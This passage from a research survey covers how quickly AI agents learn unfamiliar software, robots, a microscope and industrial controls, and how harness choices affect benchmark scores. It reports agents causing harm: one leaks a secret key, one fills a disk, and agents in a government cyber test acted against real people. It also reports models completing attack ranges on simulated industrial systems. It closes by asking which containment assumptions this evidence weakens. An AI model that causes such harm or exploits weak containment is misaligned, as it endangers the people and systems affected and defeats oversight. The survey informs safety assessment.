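A more direct test showed a much smaller effect. Sarbloh scored 59.4% on the public games without the descriptions and 63.5% with them, though the two runs also differed in other settings. In the competition, which uses hidden games, adding persistent memory raised the score from 6.06 to 10.98. The version with the full perception system then scored 16.53, but its memory had also been changed. Memory may therefore have helped Sarbloh as much as perception did.

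Banwait describes the final score as 13.7 times that of The Duck, which won the competition's first milestone prize, but the two entries used different models. Faisal describes The Duck as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. When Banwait gave The Duck the same model and hardware as Sarbloh, it completed 129 distinct public levels over four attempts at each game, while Sarbloh completed 143 in one attempt.

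Results from stronger models also count against a general perception bottleneck. AVO received the games only as text grids and still scored 100%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect in AR25 but didn't settle on it, and kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Better descriptions probably help weaker models most.

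Condensing a model's memory can harm its performance. In one of Banwait's failed designs, the harness saved space by replacing the model's old code with short comments. The model then wrote comments instead of code in 97.7% of its turns and completed none of 97 levels.

### Which score describes the model

The dispute over these scores began with ARC Prize's choice of a simple harness. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize reasoned that a simple harness makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. A tailored harness can also contain part of the solution. Noqta, a technology blog, reports that in ARC Prize's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness built around particular public games.

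OpenAI's main objection is that the official harness ran Sol differently from how it runs in training and in OpenAI's products. Retained reasoning and compaction aren't specific to these games, and any developer who uses OpenAI's API can turn them on. The simple harness may also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The Decoder raises the possibility that ARC Prize used an older type of interface for them, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

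ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted much of this argument. According to The Decoder, he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to all API users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and cost.

One objection is that this gives developers too much control over the comparison. The blog post *Entries for August 24, 2026* points out that the idea that a model and its harness are inseparable is convenient for companies that sell both. It proposes running each benchmark both in a standard harness, chosen by a neutral body or an industry consortium, and in the harness the developer trained the model to use. Testers would then report how much the scores differ.

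ARC Prize now publishes both scores. In December, the gap was 47.7 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra couldn't gain more than about 30 points because it already scored 70.3%, so its smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that it depends less on its harness.

Publishing results from both setups also makes misleading comparisons easier to spot. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledges that its own coverage did too. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which was still a very large improvement over Sol.

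Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The Standard score depends partly on how well a model writes notes for itself, which is a different ability from learning quickly. In Liu and colleagues' data, Astra lost track of far more rules in that harness than with its reasoning preserved. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under the same restriction, but the Provider Adapter better shows what a model can do for a user who sets it up well, which matters more for dangerous-capability evaluations. A low score in a simple harness is weak evidence that a model can't learn an unfamiliar system, since a user may be able to supply the missing memory by changing two settings.

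## Unfamiliar screens: agents exploring graphical software

Memory also helps agents operate ordinary software through the screen. In 2023, an agent completed 49% of a set of smartphone tasks without notes and 73% with notes from its own exploration. Later agents have practised on far more programs, but few of those programs were new to the models.

### What the agent sees and does

At each step, the agent receives a screenshot, a list of the elements on the screen, or both. In OSWorld, a widely used test on a real desktop system, it responds by moving the mouse, clicking, scrolling or typing (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). It then sees the new screen and chooses its next action.

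Suppose an agent has to cancel an order in a stock-keeping program whose author has left the firm. The screen shows a tab marked "Orders", a list of names and a row of icons that includes a bin. The agent can guess more from these than from an API with random command names. But the command it needs may be three menus deep, and the bin may delete the customer's whole record without confirmation.

Mistakes also tend to be less informative on a screen. A rejected API command usually returns an error message, while a click in the wrong place often changes nothing. The agent then can't tell whether it missed the button, the button is disabled or the program is still loading.

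Labels spare an agent most of the searching. If every menu has ten entries and the right command is four levels down, there are 10,000 places to look, but an agent that understands the labels needs only four clicks. A misleading label can keep the agent searching the wrong branch for a long time.

In *GUI-explorer*, Xie, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked four models what 500 interface elements from 43 phone apps do. From a single screenshot, the models were wrong about 15% to 23% of the elements. When the models also saw the screen after someone had used the element, they were still wrong about 11% to 20%. GPT-4o, for example, misread the song-recognition icon in the Chinese app QQ Music. All four models are old, and current ones probably do better.

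### Notes from exploration

*AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much notes help an agent use apps. The agent, based on GPT-4, saw a screenshot with a number on each element and replied with commands such as "tap element 5". To explore an app, it worked on a task for up to 40 steps, compared the screen before and after each action, and wrote down what the elements did. It then attempted 45 tasks in nine apps, with at most ten steps per task.

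| Notes the agent could use | Tasks completed | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 6.9 |
| From its own exploration | 73.3% | 4.4 |
| From watching a person | 84.4% | 5.1 |
| Written by hand | 95.6% | 5.5 |

The agent completed 11 more tasks when it used its own notes. Watching a person added another five, and hand-written notes added another five. Watching helped because the agent recorded only the elements the person used and didn't explore irrelevant pages.

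Numbering the elements helped even more than the agent's own notes. When GPT-4 had to give the coordinates of each tap instead, it completed one of 45 tasks. Models have since largely overcome this obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right element on the crowded screens of professional software.

The nine apps included Gmail, YouTube and Google Maps, which GPT-4 probably knew from training. An agent without notes might therefore score below 48.9% on an obscure app it had not seen in training. *AppAgent v2* (2024) reached 84.4% on the same benchmark after exploring on its own, matching the first version's score after watching a person. With notes from manual exploration, it reached 93.3%.

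Xie and colleagues' agent explores more systematically. It proposes up to ten tasks for the current screen, tries each for at most 30 steps, and then proposes new tasks from wherever it ends up, to a depth of five levels. It recorded more than 1,300 notes on 46 apps. On the hardest English single-app tasks in SPA-Bench, a test that uses mainstream phone apps, these notes raised the completion rate of an agent based on GPT-4o by 12.2 percentage points, to 53.7%.

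These limits don't show how many actions the learning took, because a full search to that depth could follow about 100,000 paths in a single app. The agent also had some documentation. Every Android app contains a file that lists its main parts under names such as "PaymentActivity", and the agent used this list to choose its tasks. Xie and colleagues name this reliance on the list as a limit of the method, because websites and desktop programs have no equivalent.

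### Finding the way back

To try a second button on a screen, an agent first has to return to that screen. Angluin's learner can reset the machine before every query, but an app's "back" button is less reliable. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) describes an agent that explores apps on real devices and tries to go back after every action. If it lands somewhere unexpected, for instance because a pop-up has appeared, it adds the unexpected result to its map of the app and repeats a known route from the start screen. If it knows no route, it restarts the app.

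The agent in *UI-KOBE* (2026) also builds a map and takes only one action at a time, so that it can tell which action caused which change. It recognises a familiar screen by comparing its description with earlier ones, and then comparing the screenshots. This may fail when different states look the same, which is also why hidden states make machines hard to learn. For example, a shop's front page can look the same whether the basket is empty or full, but the "pay" button behaves differently.

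Returning to the previous screen doesn't undo everything either. If the agent has sent a message or placed an order, going back only hides the result, so exploring on a copy of the program is safer.

The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) concludes that exploration saves actions only when something guides it, such as a reusable map or a guess about what the user wants. This fits how menus branch: if each menu has ten items, an unguided search grows tenfold with each level.

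### Hundreds of practice runs

AppAgent and GUI-explorer store what they learn as notes and leave the model unchanged. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trained UI-TARS, a small open model built to operate computers, on its own practice in five desktop programs, without human examples.

Two other models help train the agent. The first describes the program's opening screen and later judges the agent's attempts. The second writes a guidebook to the program and sets simple tasks. After each round, training makes the agent's correct actions more likely and its mistakes less likely, and the second model updates the guidebook and sets harder tasks. In the presentation program Impress, for example, the agent first had to draw a rectangle. Drawing it opened a panel with settings for colour and transparency, so the next tasks asked for a green rectangle and a half-transparent red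 one.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed. Each specialist practised on one program. The combined agent learned from the specialists' successful runs and then practised on all five programs.

| Program | Practice runs by the specialist | Before practice | Specialist | Combined agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code (code editor) | 864 | 13.0 | 37.7 | 40.5 |
| GIMP (image editor) | 934 | 23.1 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
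| Impress (presentations) | 912 | 4.3 | 22.0 | 22.7 |
| VLC (media player) | 557 | 11.8 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Writer (word processor) | 978 | 4.4 | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| All five | 4,245 | 11.3 | 32.2 | 34.5 |

People completed 74.5% of the same tasks. At about nine actions per run, each specialist needed roughly 5,000 to 9,000 actions to reach its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro finished its first task with scrambled commands in about 40 actions. This is mostly because training changes a model a little at a time, whereas a strong model can use a single observation as soon as it is in memory.

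Practice helped only when the agent received reliable feedback. When Sun and colleagues used a general-purpose model to judge the agent's attempts, its success rate on VS Code fell from 13.0% to 11.6%. With a judge trained for the task, the same training method raised the rate to 34.8%. Even so, about a quarter of the OSWorld attempts that this judge marked as successes were actually failures. This could be a serious obstacle with unfamiliar software, because a program rarely confirms that users have done what they meant to do.

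### Specialist software and carry-over

The five programs in that experiment are popular, and the model that wrote the guidebooks had probably read about them in training. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested four scientific programs, using the newer UI-TARS-1.5. They describe these programs as truly new to the model.

| Program | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| ChimeraX (molecules) | 12.4% | 23.5% |
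| GRASS GIS (maps) | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 11.6% | 21.3% |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 4.9% | 11.5% |

Practice added an average of 9.5 percentage points on the unfamiliar programs, compared with 4.2 on three OSWorld programs that UI-TARS-1.5 already handled better. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model's original training had targeted OSWorld. After practice, the agent still failed about five out of six tasks on the unfamiliar programs.

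The choice of practice tasks also mattered more on Celestia than on VS Code. An earlier method, NNetNav, did about as well as SEAgent's guidebook on VS Code (43.6% against 42.3%) when the same model wrote the tasks. On Celestia, it reached 5.1% against the guidebook's 12.1%. According to Sun and colleagues, NNetNav tends to produce many similar tasks, so the agent never tries some of the program's functions.

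It is less clear whether practice on one program helps with another. The combined agent beat each program's specialist, which suggests that some of what it learned was general. But it had more training than any specialist and had practised on all five programs. A test on a program it had not practised on would be stronger evidence.

Xie and colleagues came closer to such a test. They gave their agent notes from exploring the apps in another benchmark, AndroidWorld, and tested it on SPA-Bench. Its success rate rose by 4.3 points, about a third of the gain from notes on SPA-Bench's own apps, so most of the benefit came from knowing the particular app.

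None of these studies altered a familiar program the way *ScrambleToolBench* scrambled command names. An experimenter could separate prior knowledge from learning by swapping the icons in a word processor and rearranging its menus while leaving its functions unchanged, much as Dubey and colleagues redrew their platform game.

### OSWorld and its successors

The best agents have nearly solved the original OSWorld, whose 369 tasks take people about two minutes each. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed the top system at 90.2% in August and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, as saturated for specialised agents on simple tasks.

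These scores are weak evidence of how well agents handle unfamiliar software on first use, because the programs are so well known. A model may have read GIMP's manual and hundreds of tutorials, and may have trained on screenshots of it. Before practice, UI-TARS-1.5 completed 51.5% of the tasks in GIMP and none in GRASS GIS. Part of that gap may come from harder tasks, but testing GIMP alone would not have revealed it.

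*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is harder and somewhat less familiar. Its 108 tasks take people a median of 1.6 hours. The tasks involve specialist programs and 31 websites that the developers host, including a visa application portal and an outdated expenses system. An agent won't have used these exact sites before, although many imitate well-known services.

The strict score counts only fully completed tasks, while the partial score also gives credit for finished steps. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 20.6% strict and 54.8% partial. On a revised set of tasks from August, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41.7% strict and 77.9% partial, according to the software company Vellum, which took the figures from Anthropic. Scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. On the tasks that work without internet access, OpenAI reports partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which took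 about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about 75 minutes.

Agents in the June tests rarely failed because they couldn't work the controls. More often they lost track of something that wasn't on the screen, such as an employee number that appeared only in an old expenses report. They spent less than 7% of their effort fixing mistakes. Some also did damage. One published a project that contained a secret access key, and another noticed that the disk had 398 MB left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. Newer models seem more careful. In OpenAI's own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra.

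Even on unfamiliar sites, the overall score doesn't measure how fast an agent learns. An agent may fail an expenses claim because it never understood the form, or because it understood the form but missed an email. Some jobs also come with instructions, and 22 of the 108 test whether the agent can follow a tutorial. Running the other jobs with and without a manual, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2023, would show how much the lack of documentation hurts performance.

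Agents' Last Exam covers more specialist work, with over 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields in real software. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. But only 34% of the public tasks have graphical software as their main tool, according to XLANG Lab, so an agent could score high largely by writing code.

### Bypassing the screen

Agents often avoid the graphical interface when they can. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these and the graphical interface. An agent that struggles with a program's menus may therefore still finish the task.

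Most websites get their data through internal APIs, which are built for the site's own use and usually undocumented. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) compares calling these APIs with loading the pages in a browser. The study tests and promotes a product made by Unbrowse, where Tham works.

On 94 sites the product had already learned, a call averaged 950 milliseconds, compared with 3,404 for the browser. It also learned 18 of 20 sites that were new to it. The first visit took a median of 8.2 seconds and an average of 12.4, and later calls took a median of 0.64 seconds. Going by the averages, the time saved would make up for the slow first visit after about four calls.

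The perfect success rate on the 94 sites means little, because Tham and colleagues chose those sites from the product's own index and left out tasks for which the browser couldn't produce the same answer. The result of 18 out of 20 is more informative, though the sample is small. The main tasks all involved only looking up information, such as a price or a weather report, so the results don't show how reliably the method can change anything on a site.

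The browser followed a fixed script written for each task. An agent that had to look at every page and decide where to click would probably have been much slower. GUI-explorer, for example, took 66 seconds per step, including 28 seconds to rank its notes. Skipping the screen could speed up an agent more than the study found, at least on sites that allow it. The median speed-up was only 2.1 times on sites with strong protection against automated visitors, compared with 6.8 times on unprotected ones.

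## Robots, drones, laboratory instruments and industrial controls

Like most software, robots and laboratory instruments usually accept commands from code, but their commands move real objects, so some mistakes, such as collisions, can't be undone. In August 2025, Anthropic's best model couldn't connect to a commercial robot dog. Ten months later, a newer model connected to one and programmed it in about ten minutes, although it still couldn't make the dog fetch a ball.

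### A robot dog and a beach ball

In the first phase of *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to bring a beach ball back to a patch of artificial grass. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and what its members already knew.

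After practicing with the manufacturer's controller, the teams had to connect their laptops to the dog, read its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), write a program to drive it, track its position and detect the ball. Finally, the dog had to find and return the ball on its own.

There are several ways to connect to this robot, and some online advice about them is wrong. The team without Claude spent the whole morning trying to connect. It believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method, and eventually got a hint from the organisers. The team with Claude worked through the options faster and avoided the false claims.

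Claude's team completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long overall. It was slower at tracking the robot dog's position and at writing the control program, though its program was easier to use. Its members miscalculated a distance and sent the dog towards the other team's table, and an organiser had to grab the dog and switch it off.

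Anthropic had checked beforehand whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, and the model got stuck trying to connect. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) describe the second phase in another post titled *Project Fetch*. In that phase, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged the laptop into the robot dog, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let it move on after each task. The model's times are averages of three trials.

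| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| The same four and detecting the ball | not finished | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the other team. Much of its code worked the first time. It got ball detection to work, but used an outdated method that probably made one trial much slower.

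The model failed to fetch the ball. Its program could walk the robot dog behind the ball and knock it towards the grass, but couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there. The dog needed to notice quickly when the ball was rolling off course and adjust the next push. People controlling the dog by hand could do this after some practice, but the program that Claude's team wrote in 2025 couldn't. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and better supporting software.

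The difference in speed is large enough to take seriously even with only two teams and three trials, but the experiment covered one robot and a few simple tasks. Plugging in the laptop may also have answered part of the question that delayed the team without Claude. The robot is a commercial product with public but unreliable documentation, some of which Opus 4.7 had probably seen in training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can quickly find the right method in poor documentation, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it could learn to operate a robot that nobody has written about.

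Anthropic had made no special effort to teach its models robotics, so the improvement came from general progress. That is one reason the company wants to monitor this ability, which it thinks could improve abruptly.

### Drones

For *Project Pilot*, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which built a benchmark called Drone-Bench. Agents write code for a drone that must find and follow a particular person in an office. The job has five parts: making a map from video, finding the drone's position on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. The agents work in a simulator, and they pass a part if their code does at least as well as code that Andon Labs wrote with help from coding agents.

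Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, and newer models generally got further on every part of the test. In its best of ten runs, Claude Fable 5, the best model, reached the required level on four parts. The exception was making the map, where the highest score was about 47% of that level. Its average run reached the required level on three parts. Average results have trailed the best ones by about six months, which matters for a drone because a single bad run can end in a crash.

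On the real drone, Fable 5's code recognised and followed the person better than Andon Labs' code did. But Fable 5's code couldn't get the drone from room to room, because errors in its map carried over into later parts of the job, and it flew the drone at a wall it had misidentified as a doorway. Anthropic points out that the whole job may suddenly become possible once a model can make an accurate map, even though each skill has improved gradually. Models newer than Fable 5 may already be closer to doing the whole job. The trials used slow drones, a single floor plan and few people, so they don't show how well agents would do outdoors or in a crowd.

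Holder's *drone bench* is a separate project with almost the same name. It tests whether models can write the code that estimates a drone's motion and controls its flight.

### Learning a robot by practice

Agents need practice to do harder tasks. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAX, a harness in which a coding agent tries a task on a robot, examines what went wrong and gradually turns what works into a program. Each attempt, or episode, takes place in a new scene. The model doesn't change, and everything the agent learns is in the code and notes it keeps. After a fixed number of episodes, the program usually has to do the task without the agent, in scenes not used in practice.

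The table shows average success rates on two sets of simulated tasks. In the first, the robot arms have human-like hands with 16 joints each, and the agent gets pictures of the finished task. In the second, the robot is a humanoid, and the agent gets three recorded demonstrations per task.

| Practice episodes | 11 tasks with robot hands | 7 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 44.8% | 62.4% |
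| 8 | 86.9% | 65.5% |
| 16 | 91.3% | 71.2% |
| 32 | 96.7% | 80.7% |

Individual tasks progressed much less smoothly. On one robot-hand task involving a pair of glasses, the program succeeded 100% of the time after eight episodes, 55% after 16 and 93% after 32. Each figure comes from a separate practice session, so luck probably explains much of the variation. In another benchmark, extra practice made little difference to a program for hanging up mugs, which succeeded between 33% and 39% of the time whether the agent had practised for 16, 32 or 64 episodes.

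These figures are closer to the hundreds of practice runs that SEAgent needed for each desktop program. They aren't comparable with the action counts from *ARC-AGI-3*, because an episode contains many actions.

RAX gives the agents a set of commands and documents the robot's movements, limits and common failures. But in a two-handed task, the agent had no description of the hands. It spent its first episode moving one joint at a time, watching the results through its wrist cameras, and working out where the fingertips were. Its estimate for the thumb was within 1.1 mm of the official model. This strategy, like pressing each of the five unlabelled buttons once, worked because each action had a visible and repeatable effect.

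RAX's programs also worked fairly well after objects were moved. When objects swapped places on a simulated table, the programs' success rate fell from 98.5% to 76.0%, and up to five more episodes per task raised it to 84.4%. The best of the conventional systems in the comparison, which learn by imitating demonstrations, fell from 98.8% to 42.3%. RAX's programs locate every object again on each run, so a new position usually doesn't affect them.

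Agents controlling real robots learned some lessons from accidents. After a mobile robot swung its rear into a cabinet while turning, the agent began checking the space around the base before every move. After a robot arm hit a camera with its elbow, the agent used only more natural postures. RAX rejects commands that exceed the robot's own limits, but this didn't prevent either collision. Learning from accidents is acceptable when the damage is minor, but not when the machine can injure someone.

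### One agent, several robots

In *RACAS*, Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on a wheeled robot, an underwater vehicle and a jointed robotic limb. Some of them had helped develop the limb and had described it too recently for the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, to have known about it.

A person adapted the system by rewriting only the prompt, which described the robot, listed four to nine commands with names such as "move forwards", and stated the task. The robot had to find an object that wasn't visible from its starting position and, in most cases, approach it. The table gives the average number of commands the robot used. The last column gives the number it would need if it knew where the object was.

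| Robot | Random commands | RACAS | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, simulated | 25.0 | 16.4 | 10 |
| Wheeled robot, real | not tested | 25.8 | 7 |
| Robotic limb | 22.1 | 9.6 | 3 |
| Underwater vehicle, small tank | not tested | 14.0 | 5 |
| Underwater vehicle, large pool | not tested | 19.2 | about 5 |

RACAS completed every task. The random runs stopped after 25 commands, so their true averages would be higher. Most of the extra commands were used to search for the object, and once a camera had detected it, the robot moved towards it in an almost straight line. That was possible because the commands had meaningful names and simple effects. An agent can control an unfamiliar robot without much difficulty when someone has already reduced its controls to a short list of such commands.

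*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks. The models received camera images and chose where the robot's hands should go, and a shared harness converted these choices into joint movements. Scores are percentages, with partial credit for completed steps. Paimon, the last system in the table, is a specialised robot-control model that leads the benchmark's overall ranking.

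| Model | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 |
| Paimon | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 |

The general models understood the tasks about as well as the specialised one or better, but were much worse at insertion, pouring, scooping and similar work. (Gemini 4 Argon ran at a lower reasoning effort than the others.) Most failures occurred because the model didn't work out how to grip an object. For example, GPT-6 Astra gripped a pot badly when the prompt only named the task, but did much better when the prompt explained how to hold it.

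One of the study's smaller tests is similar to removing a machine's manual. It withholds the gripper's dimensions and the description of how its fingers make contact, which the harness normally gives the model. Without this information, Astra completed seven of ten tasks instead of nine. That difference could easily be chance, but the average number of decisions also rose from 16.7 to 51.6, and the average time from 32.5 to 68.3 minutes. The missing description seems to have led to extra attempts more than outright failures, much as scrambled names did for the strongest models in *ScrambleToolBench*.

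Astra also put away a chess piece with four different robots, using the same set of commands for each. It didn't have to learn how each robot moves, because the harness contained a model of every robot and calculated the joint angles. When it controlled two robotic hands directly, each with 20 joints, it failed to pick up and stack bowls, even after the researchers gave it the positions of the fingers and palms. RAX's agents did well on other tasks with similar hands after practising and writing programs. Astra's failure may therefore have more to do with deciding each movement as it goes than with what such a model could eventually learn.

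### A microscope with an invisible tip

In all of these robot tests, a camera could show the agent most of what mattered. A scanning tunnelling microscope is harder to learn because its most important part, the end of its metal tip, is invisible. The microscope maps individual atoms by moving the tip across a surface, so close that a small electric current crosses the gap, and measuring that current. This only works well if the tip ends in a single sharp point. Researchers try to improve a bad tip by tapping it on the surface or applying a short voltage pulse, then take a new image to see whether the tip got better or worse.

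In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this job to language models. Their harness let an agent read a setting, change it at once or gradually, and run certain named actions. After each change, the harness automatically returned the relevant measurements.

A human expert first taught the agent the usual procedures and how to tell dirt on the sample from a fault in the tip. The agent initially had to ask permission before acting, but gradually gained more freedom. It saved what it learned in written notes. In a final supervised run it produced a good tip, but only after two messages from the operator. During that run it changed one setting gradually instead of at once, which made each tap last far longer than the agent had planned.

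Cheng and colleagues then started two runs with only a prompt. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol began with a tip that the researchers had deliberately spoiled and produced a good one in 70.8 minutes. It chose a gentler tapping method than the one it had learned, and pulled the tip back when an image showed a bump rising towards it. In the second run, the motor that moves the tip to new areas had jammed, as the prompt mentioned. Claude Opus 5 made four short moves, checked the result after each, and finished in 116 minutes. A human expert confirmed both results.

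The second run also shows why a fixed list of steps wouldn't have been enough. Opus 5 applied two identical voltage pulses, and the first made the tip worse while the second sharpened it. Angluin's method wouldn't work here either, because a tip that has changed shape can't be reset.

The two times exclude the apprenticeship, so they measure how fast an agent works after training, not how fast it learns an unfamiliar instrument. GPT-5.4 mini had the training and the same warning about the jammed motor, but it soon went back to long moves and never produced a good tip.

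The agents did worse when the instrument was in a state that their training and tools didn't cover:

- **Bent tip.** The operator bent a tip on purpose and didn't mention it. The agent noticed strange spikes in the current and suggested that the tip had a second point, but it never considered that the tip might be bent. It stopped after trying every procedure it had. The human expert then took over and couldn't get a good image either, so the measurements may not have been enough to identify the problem.
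- **Dirty sample.** An agent with a new, straight tip searched for 222 minutes without finding a clean area and recommended replacing the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by hand, which the software can't do. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with a single mild tap, so the tip had probably been almost good enough already.
- **Unannounced jam.** When the motor first jammed, the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the sample onto the glue around it, and ordered longer moves. It later realised that the number of steps it had ordered didn't tell it how far the tip had moved. The operator explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage, a setting that the agent couldn't change for safety reasons. Another 6,000 steps then moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres, but the agent eventually delivered a good tip.

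In the first and last cases, the agent noticed a problem but chose an explanation it had learned during the apprenticeship. Qwen made a similar mistake in *ScrambleToolBench* after its search command changed. A human expert can look at the microscope or turn part of it by hand, but the agent could use only the measurements and controls that the software offered. Reasoning could not make up for any that were missing.

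### Industrial controls

Industrial control systems run machinery such as pumps and valves in factories and power stations. The main public results on agents and these systems come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks a model has to attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two, a company network and an industrial control system called Cooling Tower.

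In spring 2026, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could complete the industrial range. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It completed the company network in six of ten. With so few attempts, its true success rate on the industrial range could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%.

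These counts are poor evidence about learning unfamiliar machinery. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the models that failed got stuck in the ordinary computer network, not in the control system. AISI warned that Mythos Preview's earlier failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The failures are therefore weak evidence that agents can't learn to operate such machinery. The later successes don't show how quickly a model would learn a real plant's controls either, since a simulation may leave out the delays, faulty sensors and worn parts that make real machinery hard to understand.

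AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after it reported in August that agents in one of them had acted against real people. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI has built. Current models would therefore probably complete Cooling Tower in more than three of ten attempts.

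### What slows agents down

Connecting to the machine was the first obstacle in 2025, and for the robot dog that obstacle has almost disappeared. But Project Fetch is the only one of these studies that really tested whether an agent could make the connection itself. In the others, engineers had already connected the robot or microscope and given the agent a list of commands. A secret protocol or a lack of digital controls could still block an agent for a long time.

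Perception remains a more general problem. Across four comparisons, RAX's agents averaged 31.1% with cameras that also measured distance and 13.8% with ordinary images. On RoboColiseum, noisy, partly blocked or missing camera images cut GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions from 96% to 18%, while Claude Opus 5.5's score fell only from 97% to 76%. Better sensors and models should help, but on the microscope no available sensor showed the shape of the tip.

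Good perception doesn't guarantee fine control. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the exact position of every object in a simulator. It solved 85% to 96% of the tasks in three benchmarks, averaging between two and 26 attempts per task, but never managed to insert a peg into a hole. RAX's agent later learned to insert real pegs with 0.1 mm to spare. Its camera misjudged distances at close range, so the agent lowered the arm in small steps and measured the height of the board by touch. The models and set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that agents can do precise work if they get precise feedback during the task. The robot dog's program lacked this feedback-based control when the ball rolled off course.

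When an agent first uses an unfamiliar interface, it spends most of its time reasoning. RAX's first successes on a real robot arm show this, as do later runs in which the finished program worked alone. The two tasks were putting a banana in an air fryer and rebuilding a tower of irregular blocks.

| Task | Who chose the actions | Reasoning or computing | Robot working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air fryer | Agent | 72.3 min | 2.9 min |
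| Air fryer | Its program | 18 s | 2.5 min |
| Tower, six blocks | Agent | 17.2 min | 9.3 min |
| Tower, seven blocks | Its program | 10 s | 10.9 min |

Writing a program removes almost all the reasoning time from later runs. It is also the only practical way to control something that moves quickly. Andon Labs first considered letting models choose each of the drone's movements, but found that the models were bad at this and far too slow to follow anyone. On RoboColiseum, Astra made about one decision every two minutes.

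As models get faster, agents will spend less time reasoning, and the machine's speed will matter more. In a simulator, an agent can reduce the wait by practising on several copies at once. Four of RAX's agents in four simulated kitchens learned to make toast in 4.9 hours, while one agent working alone took 13.7 hours and ended up with a worse program. Few owners of an industrial furnace have spare ones for an agent to practise on in parallel. If a process takes an hour to settle after each change, 30 trials on one machine take 30 hours, however fast the agent thinks.

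## Which containment assumptions the evidence weakens

Some safeguards work only if AI systems can't do certain things. An engineer might leave a pump's control software without a password, for example, because nobody outside the plant knows its commands. Such a belief is a containment assumption. The evidence on learning speed bears on four of them:

- An unfamiliar system is a barrier in itself.
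- Learning an unfamiliar system takes so long, and causes so many visible errors, that people will notice.
- Physical equipment is out of reach.
- A model that failed a test last year still can't do the task.

Most published statements that unfamiliar systems are slow to learn come from industrial security and were written mainly with human attackers in mind. Plant owners may apply the same reasoning to AI agents, which learn differently.

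### Unfamiliarity as a barrier

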